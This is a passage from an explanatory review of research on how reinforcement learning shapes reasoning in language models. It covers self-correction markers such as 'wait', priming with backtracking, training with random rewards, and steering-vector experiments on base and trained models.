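| Olmo 3 7B | zero-RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | zero-RL | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The main result concerns 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine base models without the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. The two models built on Qwen2.5-32B make the clearest comparison. Zero-RL brought one to 91.4% accuracy, and it wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Fine-tuning on R1's traces brought the other to 89.5%, and it wrote the word about once every 300 tokens. (Their starting accuracies differ because the base model did much worse with one prompt format than with the other, so some of the first model's gain is only adjustment to its prompt.)

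Fine-tuning on reasoning traces led 13 of 14 models that had not previously used "wait" to write it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception was NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

The figure of 17 out of 18 excludes some released models under a rule that Kou and colleagues added partway through. The rule leaves out any model that reached less than half its published accuracy in these tests or often ran out of space. It makes little difference, since the result without it would be 22 out of 23. All the runs used English-language mathematics and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they did not include R1-Zero, whose base model has 671 billion.

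General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only run in which "wait" became common. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000, more than a hundred times as often. Most uses were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The same recipe left a related 14-billion-parameter model at 0.04, just under the threshold. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same 4-billion-parameter base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03. They suggest that the word was latent in this base because a late stage of Qwen3's pretraining included more reasoning and synthetic data. The numbers fit that suggestion, since at the base model's rate, ten million sampled tokens would contain about 23 uses of "wait" for reinforcement learning to amplify.

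A base model that already writes "wait" doesn't always write it more often after reinforcement learning. The released zero-RL versions of Olmo 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B both wrote it more often. But when Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. With a small KL penalty, the outcome was unclear.

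Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait" entirely. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions with "Wait," at the start of sentences, after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word didn't appear once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also vanished when the length limit was much higher, which suggests that it didn't disappear only because training favored shorter responses. That was a possibility because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the original limit and received no reward. In these solutions "wait" was little more than a way to open a sentence, and training a model to write a marker evidently isn't enough to make the marker survive reinforcement learning.

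### Whether "wait" signals an error

If "wait" were only a verbal habit, it should be as common after correct steps as after mistakes. To test this, Kou and colleagues copied the opening steps of correct solutions and added one arithmetic error to each copy. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker such as "wait" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of continuations with a marker when the opening steps contain an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share when they are correct.

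Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, turns these rates into two numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is zero if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion, c, measures how readily the marker appears regardless of errors, and is lower when the marker appears more readily.

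Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of errors and 19.9% of correct openings, which gives a d′ (sensitivity) of 0.77 and a c (response bias) of 0.46. After zero-RL, both rates rose, to 73.7% and 25.4%, giving a d′ of 1.29 and a c of about 0.01. Kou and colleagues had predicted that "wait" would lose its connection to errors during training, but the connection grew stronger.

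The base model could therefore already tell some errors from correct steps, and reinforcement learning improved this. Training did more than make "wait" more common overall. It also matched the word more closely to errors, which resembles selection. Most uses might still follow correct steps. If one step in ten were wrong, then at the rates above, about 21% of the base model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with about 24% of the trained model's.

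The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and a marker after an error doesn't mean the model fixed it. The improvement may be specific to zero-RL. In the Olmo 3 models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, d′ rose only from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion.

### Why Qwen models can reflect without writing "wait"

Liu and colleagues found plenty of self-reflection in Qwen2.5 base models, while Kou and colleagues found almost no uses of "wait" in the same family. These findings are compatible, mainly because the two studies searched for word lists that barely overlap. Liu and colleagues' list excludes "wait", and the phrases it found most often in Qwen2.5 were ones like "check again", "double-check" and "re-evaluate". Llama models tended to use "think again", and some of the phrases common in Qwen2.5 never appeared in DeepSeek's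 models. Liu and colleagues suggest that different pretraining data could explain these differences. Gandhi and colleagues, who labeled behaviors instead of counting words, also found more checking in a Qwen base model than in a Llama one.

The gap is wider because the two studies used different units. Liu and colleagues counted a question if at least one of eight responses was positive, whereas Kou and colleagues calculated a rate over all the tokens sampled. If a model double-checked its work in one of the eight responses to each question, and each response was 500 tokens long, the first method would count every question, while the second would give a rate of 0.25 per 1,000 tokens.

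The prompt and sampling settings also affect how much checking a model shows. Liu and colleagues report that the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when they gave it only the question and none when they used DeepSeek's prompt format. A model that solves nothing with one format may not show its usual checking there either. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, can have a large effect on counts of words such as "wait". The final zero-RL version of Olmo 3 wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, where 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit.

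The absence of "wait" in most zero-RL runs doesn't mean that those models learned no checking, or that their base models did none. Kou and colleagues looked for other conversational openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", in their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math and found that none had replaced "wait". But that search would miss a sentence such as "We should double-check this result" or a silent return to an earlier step. Yang and colleagues mention Xie and colleagues' replication of R1's training, in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without adopting the "Wait, wait" tone.

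For the same reason, a sharp rise in how often a model writes "wait" is poor evidence that training has created reflection. The rise may reflect the model's pretraining text more than its reasoning. Testing whether a particular training run taught a model to check its work would require counting checks in any wording before and after the run, with human labels for at least a sample.

### What mid-training contributed

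Olmo 3 is the best model for tracing when these habits appear, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. During pretraining, "wait" never rose above about 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, the rate was 4.03, about 100 times the pretraining peak. In a blind review, the annotators also judged more of the sampled uses to be reflective after mid-training, 15 of 27 compared with 2 of 27 from pretraining. In that small sample, nearly half of the mid-trained model's uses of "wait" still did not involve reconsidering.

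The pretraining figure is hard to interpret because the model solved almost none of the MATH-500 problems at that stage, so it had few real solutions to check. Its predecessor, OLMo-2, could often continue usefully from a "Wait," that someone else had written. The newer model may therefore have learned during pretraining what tends to follow a "wait", and learned during mid-training to write the word itself when solving a problem.

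The mid-training data make this plausible. Ettinger and colleagues report that synthetic reasoning traces account for about 8.3 billion of the 100 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but the traces came late and were formatted as worked problems. The mix included traces from GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Google's Gemini models, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The stated purpose was to prepare the model for the later reasoning stages, including zero-RL. Kou and colleagues can link the arrival of "wait" only to the mid-training stage, not to particular examples, and that stage also added other new data. But fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word in nearly every model they examined, so the traces are the most likely source.

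Other base models resemble Olmo 3 in this respect. MiMo-7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, whose pretraining mixtures included reasoning data, write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens as base models. The four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times, whereas the Qwen2.5 base models almost never write it. For Olmo 3, at least, this was deliberate. Ettinger and colleagues say that the reasoning tasks they wrote were partly inspired by Gandhi and colleagues' finding that base models with such habits gain more from reinforcement learning.

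This complicates the amplification view. Reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 did amplify something the base model already had. But QwQ had also gone through reinforcement learning, and Kou and colleagues count 4.42 "waits" per 1,000 tokens in QwQ-32B. If Olmo 3 picked up the habit from such traces, then part of what its base model had came from another model's reinforcement learning. So finding a behavior in a model before its own reinforcement learning doesn't show whether reinforcement learning helped produce it.

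DeepSeek-V3-Base matters more to the original dispute, but the source of its reflection is harder to trace. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's training text came exclusively from plain web pages and e-books, and infers that it included reasoning traces because it contained a large amount of mathematics and code. Those traces may therefore be mostly ordinary worked solutions. They can't include R1's own, because R1 came later. This makes human writing a more plausible source of the reflection that Liu and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3-Base than of the "waits" in Olmo 3. However, some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models.

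## How starting behaviors shape what reinforcement learning improves

Many base models check and revise their work to some degree before reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show whether these habits affect what the training achieves. A model that backtracks more than another usually differs in other ways too, and any of those could explain a larger improvement. Researchers have therefore added or suppressed these behaviors in models before reinforcement learning and compared the results.

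### An unexplained gap between two models

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, giving each the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate how well a solution is going. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format another 0.1. Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began climbing to about 60%. Llama finished at about 30%, and the researchers set out to explain the difference.

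Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed them more often than the smaller Llama but less often than Qwen, and it seldom backtracked. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either. This is only a correlation. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in Qwen's pretraining data, which might simply have prepared it better for arithmetic puzzles.

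### Adding the behaviors before training

To test for a causal effect, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 worked Countdown examples before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, with instructions to use certain behaviors and avoid the others. One set contained all four behaviors, one contained only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other behavior. After priming, reinforcement learning improved Llama about as much as it improved Qwen, or more.

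Two control sets tested whether fine-tuning of any kind, or just room for longer responses, could explain the improvement. One had empty reasoning, and the other filled the reasoning with placeholder tokens to match the length of the all-behavior examples. With either control, Llama reached only about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming. The empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviors during reinforcement learning.

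Another priming set contained the right behaviors but only wrong final answers. Llama did as well after this priming as after priming with correct solutions, so it wasn't benefiting from having seen correct answers. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for solutions that a model had written itself. On Countdown, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached final accuracies within three points of each other whether its warm-up solutions were right or wrong.

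Wrong solutions can still teach a model a lot, such as how to combine the given numbers and compare the result with the target. Cai and colleagues also paired each question with the reasoning for a different question, and reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing, even though the examples had the same backtracking and format. Evidently the model has to see the behavior applied to the problem at hand, even if the attempt fails.

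When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet each of the weakened behaviors persisted when the priming examples combined it only with backtracking. Whether training keeps a behavior therefore seems to depend on which other behaviors the model has, as well as on the task. In Countdown, a model can easily try a combination and compare it with the target, so it may have little need to plan. Because every behavior set included backtracking, the experiment can't show whether verification alone would have been enough.

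*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026) used the same game and the same two models to compare priming examples written as conversations with examples written as monologues. Both sets had identical problems and correct answers. By step 150 of reinforcement learning, Llama had reached 40% after the conversations and about 18% after the monologues. This supports the finding that the form of the priming text can matter a great deal. It is less clear which feature of the text matters, since speakers who question each other will probably also check and revise more.

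### How much backtracking helps

Cai and colleagues directly varied the amount of backtracking in the examples they used to fine-tune models before reinforcement learning. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a program that searches through possible moves and wrote out its steps as text. An example with one backtrack enters one wrong branch, returns to the last good position and continues to the answer. They made similar examples for ARC-1D, in which the solver has to infer the rule that transforms a row of colored cells. The table gives final accuracy in percent. "Low" means one backtrack per example, "medium" means two (five for Sudoku), and "high" means three (ten for Sudoku).

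| Task and model | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| ARC-1D, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
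| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder search problems call for more backtracking in the warm-up. The Countdown results are consistent across all three models, and performance also peaked at one backtrack in a later test on Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model. The Sudoku results are less reliable because the smaller Qwen model scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth effect of the number of backtracks.

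The warm-up examples taught more than backtracking. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B reached 23.4% on ARC-1D, compared with 90.1% after a warm-up without backtracking. Most of that gain must have come from seeing the rules applied. On Countdown, the model reached 47.9% with reinforcement learning alone, which was higher than its score after a warm-up with either zero or three backtracks.

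Output length further complicates the picture. For Countdown, Cai and colleagues report average outputs of about 109 tokens in the condition without backtracks and 796 in the one-backtrack condition. Their sample solution with one backtrack is only a few lines long, so the trained model was probably backtracking several times per problem. If so, reinforcement learning turned a single demonstrated backtrack into a longer search.

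These experiments started from instruction-tuned models, not base models, and mostly used puzzles. In a small test on MATH problems, a stronger Qwen model rewrote the reference solutions to include one mistake and its correction. A half-billion-parameter model first trained on the rewritten solutions scored 25.7% after further training, compared with 20.8% when first trained on the original solutions.

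### Changing the text a model learns from

A model trained on Countdown examples might learn habits that work only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on general mathematical text before reinforcement learning. They searched 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon even there. They then built two training sets from OpenWebMath, each with 8.3 million tokens, one with many instances of the four behaviors and one with few. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the model trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

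This is better evidence that a general habit can transfer, but the text was no longer purely human. Qwen2.5-32B selected the documents and rewrote them as questions, first-person thoughts and answers. It was told to include the target behaviors when writing the rich set, but got no such instruction for the other set. Llama may therefore have caught up with Qwen partly by learning from text that a larger Qwen model wrote. Training a finished base model on 8.3 million more tokens is also closer to a very small mid-training stage than to pretraining.

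*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, which gave complete control over the pretraining data. The data combined general mathematical text with collections of worked problems in recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solve problems in two styles of code, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. These formats made it possible to track which part of the pretraining data the model drew on as reinforcement learning proceeded.

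Within the first pass over the training problems, a model usually settled on one format and dropped the rest. This resembles strategy selection, though models didn't always select the most accurate format. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM style, and reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and finished with lower accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format, even though TinyGSM was its most accurate.

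Neither the most common format nor the most accurate one reliably comes to dominate. A model's initial habits constrain what reinforcement learning does, but counting them is not enough to predict the result. Zhao and colleagues also found gains beyond the choice of format. After reinforcement learning on school-level problems, one of the larger models improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH-500. The study tracked formats but not backtracking or verification, which a model can use in any format.

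### Models that start with little checking

If a base model needs these behaviors to improve, models without them should stagnate. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more widely by applying zero-RL to ten base models. Each training run used about 8,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. GPT-4o then labeled the behaviors in responses to olympiad problems, including enumeration, which means trying the possibilities one by one. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for some of the models.

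| Base model | Accuracy, % | What happened to the behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | Common from the start, little change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |
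| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | Rare throughout |

Accuracy and these behaviors can change independently. The Qwen models gained about 15 points with little change in how often they checked their work, and Mistral-7B improved without ever checking much. Llama-3.1-8B came to verify more without priming, so the trouble Gandhi and colleagues had with a smaller Llama model on Countdown doesn't extend to all Llama models.

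Mistral-Small-24B is the hardest case for the claim that the behaviors must be present before reinforcement learning begins. Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging "from scratch". In one example, the trained model substitutes a solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails and writes "let's try another possibility". Kou and colleagues found almost no uses of "wait" in a zero-RL version of this model, so counting that word would not have detected the change.

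But a behavior that is "near 0%" in the base model could still appear often enough during training for reinforcement learning to build on it. Zeng and colleagues also show that the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base on two competition benchmarks when both had up to 128 tries per problem. They take this as evidence that training did more than rerank existing answers. The result rules out simple reranking within 128 samples, but a training run draws many more samples than that.

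Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before reinforcement learning. It started with higher accuracy than it did without this step, but it ended with lower accuracy and checked and backtracked less. The effect was stronger after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100. This fits the priming results, although fine-tuning on short solutions may also have narrowed the model's range of approaches in other ways.

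### Training with random rewards

Removing the useful information from the reward is the most direct way to show that reinforcement learning draws on existing abilities. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward given for | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
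| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, yet training the model on them produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models, however, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

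Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then makes up its output because it can't run code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions before training and in up to 95.6% when trained with random rewards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. If those two success rates had stayed fixed, the increase in code would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have chosen code for easier problems. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

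According to Shao and colleagues, GRPO's clipping rule can make random rewards favor a common habit. Suppose the rule stops an update once a token's probability has changed by 20%. If a token starts with a probability of 90%, the rule limits its fall at 72% but never limits its rise, because the upper limit is 108%. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and common tokens tend to become more common. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

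Later work has disputed both this explanation and the size of the effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what the base model can do with a better prompt. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% on MATH-500 from the same base model by giving it only the question, while Shao and colleagues' model reached just 70.8% after training with random rewards. The test settings differed, but most of the gain from training could come from making up for a poor prompt.

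Memorized test answers are another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends its random-reward experiments by arguing that their training problems were clean, but memorized test answers could inflate a MATH-500 score regardless of which training problems were used. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that such gains may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

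Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2. At the end of pretraining, the model's starting accuracy was 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the starting accuracy was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. The effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, and at some later points in mid-training random rewards lowered accuracy on average.

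Mao and colleagues even replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving only the instruction to solve a math problem. One version of the model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. The training contained neither real problems nor informative rewards, so it is hard to see how it could have taught the model arithmetic, and it must have made existing skills easier to use.

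Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that a model's own samples do not fully determine what it can gain. They trained the version from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training on the same stored solutions, with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the solutions, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later version 13.7. Something about the later version made the same training more useful, and counting the behaviors in the solutions would not have revealed it.

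### From "it helps" to "it is only amplified"

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful solutions. Their experiments establish that starting with certain behaviors makes reinforcement learning far more productive for small models playing Countdown. They don't establish that training can build only on those behaviors.

An existing behavior may even make a new one possible. A model that can backtrack once might learn to keep track of several failed branches and search them in order, combining familiar backtracks into a procedure it could not previously have completed. The long Countdown outputs in Cai and colleagues' experiment could reflect such a procedure or just simple backtracking repeated many times, and a rising count of backtracks would not distinguish the two.

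To tell them apart, researchers would need to sample the primed model many thousands of times before reinforcement learning and check whether those samples contain the complete procedures it uses afterward. They would also need to train for far longer than the 250 steps of the first Countdown experiments.

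## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

Sampling from a base model can show that it sometimes backtracks, but reveals little about why it does so at one point rather than another. To correct itself well, a model needs a routine for dropping a line of work and resuming from an earlier step, and a trigger that determines when to use that routine. A model with the routine but a poor trigger might restart after a correct step or continue past an obvious mistake.

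Text alone doesn't separate the two well, because a model that never backtracks could lack either one. So researchers have begun to read and alter the network's internal activations to find out which parts of the process a base model already has.

### Steering vectors

For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. You can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where some directions correspond to properties of the text, such as its language or tone.

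To find a direction for backtracking, researchers collect the activations at tokens shortly before a model backtracks, average them, and subtract the average at other tokens:

v = mean(activations before backtracking) − mean(activations at comparison tokens)

The result, v, is a steering vector. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations at one layer, without changing its weights. If the model then backtracks more, v helps cause backtracking and is not just correlated with it.

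### A direction the base model has but doesn't use

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (July 2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on R1's traces. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in 300 reasoning traces. They then ran the base and distilled models on the same text and computed a vector from each model's activations at layer 10 of 32.

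The vectors worked best when they came from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Steering with a strong vector from about 12 tokens back raised the share of "wait" and "hmm" in the distilled model's words from 0.7% to 52%. A vector of the same strength from the backtracking token itself raised it to only 10%. These figures measure how much the vector influences the output, not how well the model backtracks, since text that is half "wait" is no longer useful reasoning.

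The vector from the base model's activations made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the distilled model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while random vectors in so many dimensions would have a similarity near 0. Some similarity was expected, since the distilled model began as a copy of the base model and both had read the same traces, so the base vector's effect on backtracking is more telling.

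Neither vector made the base model write "wait" or "hmm" at any strength. So the base model seems to represent something that tends to come before backtracking, and fine-tuning seems to have connected that representation to backtracking itself. Ward and colleagues checked which output words the vector promotes directly and ruled out the simplest alternative, that it just makes "wait" more probable. Vectors for other steps, such as deduction or restating the problem, had much less effect. Ward and colleagues don't explain why random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often.

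Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof, based on one reasoning model. The direction is active throughout the traces, often where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it can only be part of the mechanism. In an online summary, they add that they don't know what concept the direction represents. They tested whether it was something like uncertainty but got no clear answer.

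The negative result for the base model is also narrow. The experiment tested two kinds of vector, and some other vector might have worked. It measured success by counting "wait" and "hmm", which would miss a base model that began to write "let me check that again". Because the reasoning model was distilled, the experiment is evidence about what imitation changes, and reinforcement learning might change something else.

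### Combining a base model with a trained trigger

To compare the two kinds of training, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They first identified each reasoning model's routines without deciding in advance what to look for. They gave each model about 12,000 exam questions, averaged its activations over each of some 430,000 sentences, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This is a small network that learns to describe each input as a combination of a few recurring patterns. The versions they selected had between 5 and 15 patterns and could use at most three per sentence.

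Another language model then named each pattern from example sentences. When a person independently labeled one model's 15 patterns, 14 of the labels fully or partly matched the language model's. Retraining the autoencoder from different random starting points recovered 93% of the patterns on average, so few of them depend on a particular run.

Next, Venhoff and colleagues fitted one steering vector per pattern. They ran the base model over text the reasoning model had written, found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed, and adjusted the vectors until the base model became more likely to predict the reasoning model's token.

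1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks out the most active pattern.
3. The hybrid adds that pattern's vector to the base model's activations, with a small network setting the strength, and the base model writes the token.

The base model and the vectors therefore supply the routines, and the reasoning model supplies the trigger. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

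share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for the nine pairs of models, and the share recovered as an average over MATH-500, GSM8K and another set of competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base, % | Hybrid, % | Trained, % | Average share recovered, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | zero-RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
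| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | zero-RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | zero-RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20 |
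| QwQ-32B | both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20 |

The four zero-RL models average about 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which matches their results only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled, and the average without it is about 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use routines it already has, while distillation also changes the routines.

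The hybrid recovered nothing for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues studied. This is consistent with their result. If distillation gave this model a way of backtracking that Llama-3.1-8B didn't have, then steering the base model toward backtracking should fail, whether the steering uses one vector or a whole set with a trained trigger.

However, on the two sets of competition problems, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter zero-RL models recovered only about half of the gap, compared with the 76% average. The rest of the gap comes from something that a dozen vectors can't express, and that seems to matter more for larger models on harder problems.

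### Whether distillation installs new routines or a new style

The fairest comparison is between Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which share a base model and reach similar accuracy. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and 15% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Because the two gaps are similar in size, their size can't explain this difference.

A difference in style might explain why the vectors recover less for the distilled model. In Kou and colleagues' counts, it is the only one of the two models that has picked up R1's habit of writing "wait". The vectors had to make the base model predict the reasoning model's exact words, which is harder when those words are in R1's chatty style. The vectors could therefore fit the two models differently even if both check their work by the same internal process. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that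 the low recovery for distilled models could reflect a limitation of their vectors rather than a real change in the routines.

Distillation changes more of the text than reinforcement learning does. The hybrid intervened at about 12% of tokens for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and 23% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found a similar contrast by comparing the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training. In two versions trained with reinforcement learning, the probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one and more than 98% in the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed them at many more positions.

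Even where reinforcement learning substantially changed the probabilities, the trained model's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time in one version and 90% in the other. This is consistent with the view that training selects among continuations that were already likely under the base model. But a small change would also be easier to reproduce with a few vectors than a large one, whatever kind of change it was.

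### How much the trained model contributes to the hybrid

The hybrid relies on the reasoning model at every token to determine where to intervene in the base model and which vector to use. The reasoning model's outputs also shaped the vectors. A high recovery might therefore show only that a good reasoning model can guide a weaker model.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that the guidance is too sparse to carry the answers. A rough calculation makes this less certain. If the hybrid intervenes at 6% of the tokens in a 400-token solution, it makes 24 choices. Each choice among 15 vectors can carry up to log2(15), or about 3.9 bits, for a total of about 94 bits. An AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only 10. Nothing in the training would encourage the model to encode answers this way, but the sparsity of the guidance doesn't rule it out. It is more likely that the reasoning model helps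 by detecting a wrong step in the partial solution and signaling the error through its choice of vector.

Control experiments on two of the zero-RL pairs show that the base model responds to these particular vectors, and that the choice of vector and the timing both matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing among the vectors at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the fitted vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Intervening at random positions removed the whole gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but left 28% for the larger one. Choosing vectors at random keeps the timing but no longer uses the reasoning model to pick the vector, so the drop is consistent with the suspicion that much of the gain depends on that model's choices. None of the controls tests whether the base model's own activations could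 have guided the choice instead.

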